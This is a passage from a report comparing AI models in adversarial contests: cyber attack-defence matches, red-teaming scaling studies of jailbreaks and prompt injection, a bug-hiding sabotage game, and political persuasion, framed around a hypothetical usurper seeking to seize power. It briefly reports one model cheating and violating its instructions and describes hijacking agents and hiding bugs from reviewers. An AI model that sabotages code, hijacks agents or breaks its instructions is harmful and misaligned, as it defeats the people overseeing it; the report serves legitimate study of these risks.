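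Twelve pairs, each combining an AI model with a harness, played 466 valid matches. A statistical model estimated each pair's skill at attack, defence and keeping its service available, adjusting for task difficulty and opponent strength. The researchers refitted the statistical model after each batch of matches and scheduled the next batch to be as informative as possible.

### Two models far ahead of the rest

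GPT-5.6 Sol won 83% of its matches and Claude Opus 5 won 86%, while no other competitor won more than 59%. The table lists the top three by estimated points.

| Model | Harness | Points | Matches won | Model cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 78.6 | 83% | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.8 | 86% | $30.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | at most 59% | $4.70 |

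The other nine scored between 56.3 and 67.1 points. Opus 5 was only about five points ahead of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, but won a far larger share of its matches.

The scoring rules explain how a small lead in points can accompany a large lead in wins. When one agent captures a flag, the other loses it, so the attack and defence thirds of the score always average half marks across the two sides. If the maximum is 100 and both services stay up, the two agents average 66.7 points. An agent gains 11.1 points above that average for each round by which its captures exceed its losses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.6, so it captured flags in about one more round per match than it lost them, or slightly more if its service ever failed. The margin was at least 0.6 of a round for Opus 5 and at least 0.2 for GLM-5.3. A one-round margin is enough to win a match, so an agent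 that regularly gets one will win most of its matches without ever needing a large margin.

Opus 5's higher win rate doesn't show that it is the better competitor. It joined in the eighteenth of 22 batches, and the schedule gave different agents different opponents. When the two leaders played each other, Opus 5 won three matches, lost two and drew three. A Bradley–Terry model also ranked Opus 5 first, but the difference between the top two was well within the range of chance. The win-rate and Bradley–Terry rankings disagreed on only about five of the 66 possible pairs. The top two were also nearly level overall in Game Arena.

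The reported win rates suggest that defenders with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, would usually beat a usurper with the open-weight GLM-5.3, but that the usurper would still win or draw roughly one match in four. If we treat the win rates as expected scores, an 83% record puts GPT-5.6 Sol 275 Elo points above its average opponent, and a 59% record would put GLM-5.3 at most 63 points above its own. The gap of at least 212 points gives GPT-5.6 Sol an expected score of at least 77%. This estimate is rough because the two models faced different opponents and the report doesn't explain how the win rates treat draws.

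*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but also violate its instructions. Those violations are another drawback for anyone planning a delicate operation.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both of these newer OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, CyberArena's top scorer, never did. On a single hard target, then, a newer model can succeed every time where an older one always failed. The differences between generations in CyberArena were more gradual, probably because its 40 tasks vary in difficulty and the opponents vary in skill.

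### When the target repairs itself

CyberArena tested three models alone against undefended targets before comparing models in matches. With two attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 tasks, so they looked equal on those 30. In live matches on the same tasks, their capture rates by the third round were 52%, 37% and 35%, respectively.

Defence therefore made break-ins much rarer for every agent and revealed a difference between agents that the undefended targets had hidden. The odds that GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag in the third round were about 1.1 to 1, twice the odds for GLM-5.3. These results show the contrast between a fixed opponent and one that responds, which this report earlier illustrated only with hypothetical numbers. Some of the drop in break-ins must have another cause, though, because an agent in a match has to divide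 its time between attack and defence, and an agent working alone doesn't.

GLM-5.3's capture rate was almost the same as that of Opus 4.8, a closed model, and a usurper could run nearly four copies of GLM-5.3 for the price of one GPT-5.6 Sol. If four copies attacked independently and each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. But copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, so the true figure would be lower. CyberArena didn't test teams of copies.

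The leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, differed most clearly from the other models in how quickly it made repairs. In the first round, its median time to first patch was 2.3 minutes, while the other models' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. When GPT-5.6 Sol lost its flag in one round, it lost it again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. If those rates held in both remaining rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol would lose its flag in all three rounds 19% of the time after losing it in the first, compared with 38% for the others.

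An agent can find a flaw and still lose if it acts too slowly, as Opus 4.8 did in one match against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service at 1.2 minutes. It then tested the patch with its own attack and repaired a similar weakness nearby. Opus 4.8 independently found the same flaw and two variants, all of which it could have closed quickly, but it combined the three repairs and didn't deploy them until 18.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored in all three rounds, and Opus 4.8 never captured a flag.

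Opus 4.8 arguably understood the problem better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lost, partly because it acted late. Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored in the second and third rounds, when Opus 4.8's patches were in place. In another CyberArena match, an attacker also found a way around its opponent's patch.

### Does a good attacker also defend well?

Across the twelve competitors, skill at attack correlated with skill at defence at 0.85. If this held in general, a usurper who obtained a strong attacking model would also have a strong defender, and we could describe the gap between the two sides with one number.

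Other tests suggest that how well an agent performs depends on the task and setting. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports that in a test by Cisco, GPT-6 was better at breaking in and Claude models were better at investigating and repairing. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) finds that whether attack or repair went better varied with the environment, the AI system and the group of weaknesses. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, asked agents to find and repair unidentified flaws in 250 software projects, and no agent was best across all programming languages or all types of weakness.

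The disagreement may be partly due to the range of ability among the competitors. CyberArena's competitors differed widely, and when some are much better than others at everything, the better attackers will also be the better defenders. Specialities show up more among a few models of similar strength. There is a sign of this even in CyberArena, where a model that was especially good at exploiting one type of flaw was not necessarily good at defending against it, except in cryptography.

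The rules of the game probably strengthen the correlation too. Both agents run the same software, so an agent that finds a way into its opponent's service also learns what to repair in its own, and it can test the repair with the same attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A usurper and a government would run different systems, so the usurper would learn little about the weaknesses of its own rented servers from knowing how to break into a ministry's network.

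### Why weak agents draw

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, ran an earlier set of attack-defence matches with weaker agents, and most of the matches ended level. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a Hack The Box platform. Each side had one agent to attack and one to defend. The matches show what happens when neither side is very good at breaking in, but they can't show how much a better model would help, because all the agents used the same one, Claude Sonnet 4.

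Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In nine of them, neither side captured a flag and both kept their services running perfectly. Of the 11 matches with a winner, the winning side captured a flag in only three, and in two of those the loser captured one as well. So superior attack decided one match. Uptime decided the other ten, often because a defending agent had damaged its own service, for example by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

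The agents gained some access to the opposing machine in 28% of attempts but captured a flag in only 13%. They applied a patch in 54% of cases, but they did so while keeping the service fully available in only 24%, and in only 15% did they also keep the opponent out. Balassone and colleagues conclude that whether AI favours defence depends on how strictly one defines success.

A little algebra shows why such matches end level. Suppose that the match is a single round, that the stronger side captures a flag with probability p and the weaker side with probability q, and that the match is a draw if both succeed or both fail. The stronger side wins with probability p(1 − q). Adding half the probability of a draw gives

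expected score = (1 + p − q) / 2

Only the difference between the two capture rates matters. When both rates are close to zero, the difference must be small even if one side is twice as good as the other. The difference is also small when both sides almost always get in.

| Stronger side's capture rate | Weaker side's capture rate | Stronger side wins | Draw | Weaker side wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
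| 4% | 2% | 4% | 94% | 2% | 51% |
| 60% | 30% | 42% | 46% | 12% | 65% |
| 98% | 96% | 4% | 94% | 2% | 51% |

With 13% on each side, the formula predicts that the two sides will tie on flags 77% of the time. In the Alias Robotics matches, they tied in 21 of 23, or 91%. The two machines in a match were identical, so both sides could break in if the machines were easy and neither could if they were hard.

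The same company then compared different models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025). It ran 20-minute matches between models on ten machines. It also ran them between complete agents, each in its own harness, on the two easiest machines.

| Competitor | Machines | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all ten | 40% | 40% | 20% |
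| alias1 | all ten | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | all ten | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| alias1 in CAI | two easiest | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | two easiest | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI | two easiest | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 in Qwen Code | two easiest | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Draws are common between agents of similar strength, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 lost every match. A weak agent draws only when its opponent can't break in either, and a competent opponent can always break into an easy machine.

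A written test would not have predicted Qwen3's result. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 88% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, one percentage point more than GPT-5.

Alias Robotics develops both alias1 and the CAI harness, and it wrote all ten of the attack-defence challenges, so its model's good results need independent confirmation. The evidence that alias1 beats Claude is also thin. On the two easiest machines, the win rate of alias1 equals the loss rate of Claude Code and vice versa, so they presumably played each other. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so there may have been as few as ten matches, in which case alias1 won three and lost two. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a smaller Alias Robotics model defended as well as a frontier model in several scenarios, a result that also needs independent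 confirmation.

### One hour, equal networks and no people

Each CyberArena model played in a single harness, so its score reflects both the model and the harness. The university competition showed how much the harness can matter, and Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match between model and harness could improve attack-defence results by a factor of up to 2.6. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead may come from Codex, and GLM-5.3 might do better in a harness designed for it.

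Two comparisons avoid this problem because the older and newer models ran in the same harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 11.1 points a round, that equals an improvement of 0.6 to 0.8 of a round per three-round match, if availability stayed the same. This is a real advantage, but the older model can still win many rounds.

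The equal starting positions make the matches fair but unlike most attacks. Each agent in CyberArena knows from the start that its service contains a flaw and is under attack. Government defenders may have thousands of systems to protect and no warning. On the other hand, a real target may have no flaw that the attacker's model can find. CyberArena's scoring also doesn't penalise attackers for being noticed. A usurper whose break-in is discovered a week before the coup may go to prison, and that risk would favour a model that makes fewer clumsy attempts.

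Speed matters more in short matches than in long ones. A model that needs ten minutes to write a patch loses badly in a 20-minute round, but the delay would hardly matter over a month, particularly where an organisation takes days to approve and install a repair. But a long campaign could also increase the better model's advantage, since an agent with an independent 83% chance of winning each match would win 96% of best-of-five series. Nobody has run attack-defence matches between models for long enough to find out which effect is larger.

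Human help could also change the result. After the university competition, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five puzzles it had failed, with a person watching and stepping in occasionally. Together they solved two more, which raised the agent's score from 4,900 to 5,700 points and would have put it first. On one puzzle, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, on a machine that had none. A person told it to stop and read the code instead, and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of human help, since the agent also got a second try. Still, the agent needed little help, so a usurper with a lagging model and a few skilled hackers could make up some of the gap, provided that the defenders' frontier model was working without similar help.

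## When one AI attacks and another resists, how does success depend on the gap?

In a coup, the usurper attacks and the defenders resist throughout, unlike in CyberArena, where both agents attacked and defended under the same rules. The most thorough measurements of a contest with fixed roles come from red-teaming, where one AI model tries to make another break its safety rules.

### Six hundred pairs of models

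Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 22 attackers were open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had removed. The 29 targets included both open-weight models and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, and for each pair the researchers kept the result from the best of four attack methods.

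They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics. A model that scores 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1 of answering a question correctly. The capability gap is the logarithm of the attacker's odds divided by the target's odds, so it is zero when both have the same score. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line:

log odds of a successful attack = k × gap + b

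If A is the attacker's odds on the test and T is the target's, this is the same as

odds of a successful attack = e^b × (A/T)^k

This is Tullock's formula with a head start for one side. The exponent k is the decisiveness, and it plays the same role as the slope between general ability and contest skill. The factor e^b gives the odds when attacker and target are equally able. Those odds would be even between equal chess players, but they need not be when one side only attacks and the other only resists.

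The line becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as percentages. It explained about 60% of the variation in success rates for the average target. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family of targets also worked well for predicting results against newer closed models. But those models were all more capable than any attacker, so the results tested only the lower part of the curve. A plain difference in test scores fitted slightly worse than the ratio of odds.

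### What a small gap is worth

Suppose an attacker's test score rises from 55% to 60%, roughly the difference between the Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B attackers. With k = 1.73, the value that Panfilov and colleagues used for forecasting, the odds of success rise by a factor of 1.43. How much the success rate changes depends on what it was before.

| Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|
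| 2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 98% | 98.6% |

The same improvement adds nine percentage points to the attacker's success rate in the middle of the curve and less than one at either end. A rise from 2% to 2.8% is still a 40% relative increase, which matters to an attacker who can try the same attack on many targets.

### Ability or safety training?

The earliest Llama models in the study, the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, resisted attacks far better than the general trend would predict from their test scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is the reason. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend.

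Even without these four, targets of similar ability differed so much in how well they resisted that a few points of ability hardly mattered by comparison. According to the fitted curves, an attacker that scores 45% on the test would succeed on 94% of requests against Qwen-2.5-7B but only 45% against Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's own test score is lower (41%, against Qwen's 45%). To succeed on 94% of requests against Llama, an attacker would need a test score of about 87%, and the best attacker in the study scored 62%.

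The exponent k is better evidence about ability, because each curve holds the target fixed and changes only the attacker. Most values of k were between 1 and 2.3, so more able attackers reliably did better. The effect of the target's ability is much harder to isolate. More able targets resisted better on the whole, but they may also have had more safety training, and developers rarely publish how much of it they do.

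Newer results suggest that ability alone doesn't make a model resistant. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the agent's task, so a target couldn't do well just by recognising danger. Stronger attackers lowered every target's resistance. But three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted very poorly despite high scores on general tests. A usurper who relies on such a model may therefore have a weakness that no capability index shows, because defenders could try to hijack the usurper's agents.

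### A forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their results to forecast how well human testers will do against future models. They assumed that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and took k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 as typical values. They predicted that human testers will lose their effectiveness as models overtake them.

The direction of the forecast is more certain than the level. With b = −0.79, an attacker would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally able target. But the paper also lists fitted values for individual targets. Without the four outliers, their medians are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23, which give a success rate of 77%. The table applies both sets of values to a human tester.

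| Target's test score | Success rate with the forecast's values | Success rate with the median fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 9% |

Human testers have since become less effective, at least by one measure. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because the attacks are prompt injections and were reused, not devised for each model. The same models can still be vulnerable to a capable AI attacker, so a low human success rate doesn't show that a model is secure.

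### When one success is enough

In chess, a player who loses 99 games and wins one has done badly. An attacker with the same record may have everything it wanted. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. With a 1.4% chance per try, that rises to 75.6%, so repetition turns a gap of 0.4 percentage points into one of 12.2. After 500 tries, both attackers have a better than 99% chance of at least one success, and the gap almost disappears. The weaker attacker can also catch up by trying more often, since 140 tries at 1% give about the same chance of success as 100 tries at 1.4%.

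In practice, an attacker's attempts are correlated, but making more of them still helps. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose clearly as the attacker made more attempts. Success rates therefore mean little without the number of attempts. They also depend on which harmful requests are used. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers did much better on a second set of requests than on the first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for reasons like these.

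An attacker that gets only one try, as a usurper might, must also be able to judge which of its ideas is best. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and varied the model that judged its attempts. A better judge hardly changed the success rate over 25 tries, but it raised the success rate of the single attempt that the judge ranked first.

Defenders can also cut the series short. Suppose that each failed try carries a probability d that the defenders detect the attacker and shut it out for good. The series then ends either with a success, which has probability p on each try, or with an expulsion, which has probability (1 − p)d. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is its share of the total:

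p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The race between success and detection is another Bradley–Terry lottery. If each try has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of detection (d), the attacker succeeds only 17% of the time, even if it keeps trying until it succeeds or is detected. Greater ability helps the attacker both get in and stay unnoticed. If a better model raises p to 1.4% and halves d, the attacker's overall chance of success rises to 36%.

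### Networks with an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured how much an active defender changes an attacker's results. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks, first with no defender and then against an AI agent that could repair machines, watch for intruders and block them. Without a defender, the attacker's results ranged from capturing 41% of the flags across eight networks on one platform to taking complete control of other networks. The paper's headline range for defended networks is 0–55%.

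The table includes the weaker defences, which that headline leaves out. The first four rows show the number of flags captured, and the last two show the number of machines the attacker controlled. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one protected | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
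| 6 machines, all protected | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, one protected | 20 of 30 | 18–21 of 30 | 18–20 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all protected | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Military exercise | all | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The smaller model matched the frontier one in five of the six rows, but those rows are little evidence of which is the better defender. A defender that protects only one machine out of many can't do much, however capable it is, and protecting all of them was apparently easy enough for both models. On the 30-machine network, both also made every server unreachable, which blocks an attacker but presumably blocks users too. CyberArena's scoring would have penalised making the servers unreachable.

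In the military exercise, the two defenders got the same result for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, and the attacker failed to get back in during the remaining six hours. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, but strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a similar case among language models, in which a defence that blocked nothing had a perfect record over thirty rounds because the target itself refused every attack.

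The models differed on the company network, where the defender's judgement mattered most. Opus 4.6 changed every user's password, which increased the time the attacker needed from about 4 hours to 12. However, it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system unchanged, and the attacker found one of the new passwords in that system's records. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. But it changed no passwords and later locked itself out, and the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

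As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags on the platform where Opus 4.6 captured 67. A model can therefore be nearly useless for attack but still adequate for routine defence. This helps a government that can't send its data to an outside company more than it helps a usurper, who has to attack.

The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells the smaller model, and for CYBER RANGES, which sells the military and company exercises, yet the paper declares no competing interests. Most of the defended results come from a single run. The defenders knew their networks' layout and, in the two large exercises, had a 30-minute head start. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the results probably overstate how easily a defender would notice a careful intruder. However, the defenders' instructions were written for Opus 4.6, which may have put the smaller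 model at a disadvantage.

### Hiding a bug and finding it

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) made the attacker's job harder. One coding agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. A second agent reviews the work without knowing there is a bug, and wins if it repairs the bug without breaking anything else. The agents then swap roles. Eleven combinations of model and harness played 1,500 turns.

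The reviewers won 88% of the turns. Even the best bug-hider, Claude Opus 4.8, won only 27% of its turns hiding bugs, while GPT-5.5, the best reviewer, won 99% of its reviews. The rules partly explain this imbalance. An agent could use a bug only if a fresh copy of the same model had found and repaired it, which ruled out the hardest bugs. If an agent failed to produce a valid bug, the reviewer won automatically. Without those automatic wins, reviewers still won 85% of the time.

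As in CyberArena, a small lead was enough to win most matches. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness won 55% of its turns but eight of its ten matches, with one draw and one loss. The reviewer won most turns, as expected, so there was little random variation to obscure the effect of the few it didn't win.

Results also depended heavily on the harness. Opus 4.8 won 27% of its bug-hiding turns and finished second in one harness, but won 7% and finished eighth in another.

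Minn and colleagues also compared three successive versions of the open-weight model GLM as bug-hiders against the same reviewer. The newest version, GLM-5.3, won 6 of 14 turns, while the two older versions together won 1 of 25. When GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 played each other, GLM-5.3 won 4 of its 14 turns as the bug-hider and GLM-5.2 won 1 of 13. If each model spends equal time hiding bugs and reviewing, those rates give GLM-5.3 an expected score of 60%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a one-generation gap can affect success in one role much more than the overall match score.

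A real saboteur would not have to swap roles and could hide more than one bug. In SWE-Duel, 13% of the bugs that reached a reviewer survived. If a saboteur hid ten bugs and each independently had that chance of surviving, at least one would survive 75% of the time.

### From a model to a state

How well a model refuses harmful requests affects a state's security only where the state relies on that model. If a ministry's AI agents read outside messages and can also move money or change access rights, a usurper who hijacks one of them gains whatever powers it has. The damage depends on those powers as much as on the model's resistance. An agent that needs an official's approval for each important action is therefore a much less valuable target.

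A state's resistance depends mostly on whether officers obey and officials cooperate. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers could try each request 25 times without penalty, but an officer who receives a suspicious order can warn colleagues or have the sender arrested. We therefore can't apply the values of k and b from language models to governments. There is still reason to expect one side to have a head start, because the usurper and the government have different tasks. Among the models, that head start varied so much between targets that it often mattered more than a small gap in ability.

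## Does a better model win more votes, arguments and bargains?

Politicians and negotiators, unlike chess engines and hackers, need other people's consent to win, because voters can ignore an argument and the other party can refuse a deal. This may narrow the gap between models, since the same eight models had much closer ratings in Werewolf than in chess. Experiments on human audiences test the idea more directly.

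### What ten times the compute adds to an argument

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for one side of one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

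The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points. A model six months behind, with 45% of the frontier's compute as in the earlier board-game example, would then be less persuasive by

1.59 × log₁₀(1/0.45) ≈ 0.56 points

Training and instructions mattered more than compute. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. A hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points, according to the fitted trend. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, raising its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

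The researchers also improved a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, a model with roughly fifty times the training compute. A usurper could try the same method, but it takes considerable resources. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations.

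### Do newer models change the picture?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the second of their two experiments, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side.

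| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 came first with one set of instructions and last with the other. Its two results differed by 9.4 points, more than the 6.9 points between the best and worst models overall. These estimates are uncertain by several points each, but GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the earlier experiment, where the estimate was more precise. The advice to use information therefore doesn't suit every model, and a campaign that picked the best model but the wrong instructions could end up behind a rival with a worse model.

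Even the weakest model in the first experiment was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The comparison favors the chatbots, because they had several minutes of each person's attention.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test. It compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching.

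Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Even a weaker model can write faster than anyone can read. If volume is the main source of AI's advantage over human campaigners, both sides of a conflict would have that advantage.

### Two AIs in front of one audience

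The people in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people heard both sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending the true answer and the other a false one. The share of human judges who chose the true answer rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. The odds of a judge choosing the true answer nearly doubled, even though the debaters were equally able.

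When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy hardly changed (51% before, 49% after). The copy may still have been persuasive. It defended the false answer as often as the true one, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

Having the better case evidently helps when both sides use the same model. Carro and colleagues didn't match a stronger debater against a weaker one, so we don't know how large a gap in ability would cancel that advantage.

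Hearing more than one side may also make people less likely to change their opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% after a balanced discussion.

### Why campaigns move fewer people than experiments do

Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but such contact seems to have almost no effect in real elections. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine more experiments, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and again found an average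 effect of zero.

The two results measure different things. An opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote, since most voters in a general election already have a party. Lin and colleagues' chatbot experiments, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, fit this explanation. Ratings of American candidates moved by a little over two points, while opinions on legalising psychedelics moved by 10 to 14. But candidate ratings in Canada and Poland moved by about ten, so party loyalties aren't equally fixed everywhere.

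Attention is also scarcer outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations in 2026 typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long unpaid. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports an estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but also reports that traditional methods are still easier to scale up.

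The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Rivals can speed this up by revealing what a chatbot is for. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), before the conversation began, some participants saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them. This reduced the chatbot's effect on each of the experiment's 60 issues by an estimated two points or more, whereas a tenfold increase in compute adds less than two points.

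Kalla and Broockman found exceptions. According to a PoliSciData summary, contact can work when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters, or when it happens long before the election, though early effects tend to decay. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation Working America used early experiments to find out which voters would respond. In one state, this targeting won 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than relying on polls and intuition. Knowing whom to talk to can therefore matter more than arguing slightly better, and a usurper with good local knowledge might have that advantage.

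In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns experimented with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, FiftyPlusOne suspects that many AI-made ads target online supporters, who can bring in money and followers but may not live where the election is. We don't yet know how many votes these texts and ads changed.

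A campaign doesn't have to win the attention of voters who seek out a chatbot themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans asked chatbots about the midterms, and that the chatbots sometimes recommended candidates or got voting facts wrong. Whoever controls a popular chatbot has an audience that a usurper with a downloaded model would lack, even if the two models argued equally well.

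### When one percentage point changes the winner

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A is heading for defeat by candidate B, with 496,000 votes to 504,000. If 10,000 people, or one percent of voters, switch from B to A, then A wins by 506,000 to 494,000. Each switch adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other, so the lead moves by two points. A one-point shift to the trailing candidate therefore changes the winner only if that candidate would otherwise have lost by less than two points.

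Campaigns can't know the margin in advance. Suppose a candidate's final vote share follows a bell curve around the forecast, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. One extra point then raises the chance of winning from 50% to 63% if the forecast is a tie, but only from 5% to 9% if the forecast is 45%.

We can use the same bell curve to compare different advantages in persuasion. The table assumes that the forecast is a tie and that the stronger side's AI talks to a tenth of the voters. Any opposing persuader reaches the same people, and we subtract its effect from the AI's. We treat a point of opinion as a point of vote share, which overstates the effect on votes, judging by the field experiments. The last row assumes that the half-point advantage from compute fades as fast as the AI's whole effect did.

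| Stronger side's advantage | Chance of winning if the conversations take place just before the vote | If they take place several months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI against no persuasion | 67% | 53% |
| AI against human persuaders | 57% | 52% |
| AI against a model with six months' less compute | 50.7% | 50.1% |

A side with no persuasive AI could be at a real disadvantage in a close election, but a side whose model is six months behind could make up the difference by reaching 10.5% of voters instead of 10%. The gap in persuasiveness would be larger if the frontier developer had also found a much better way to train for persuasion, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

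### What does a better bargainer gain?

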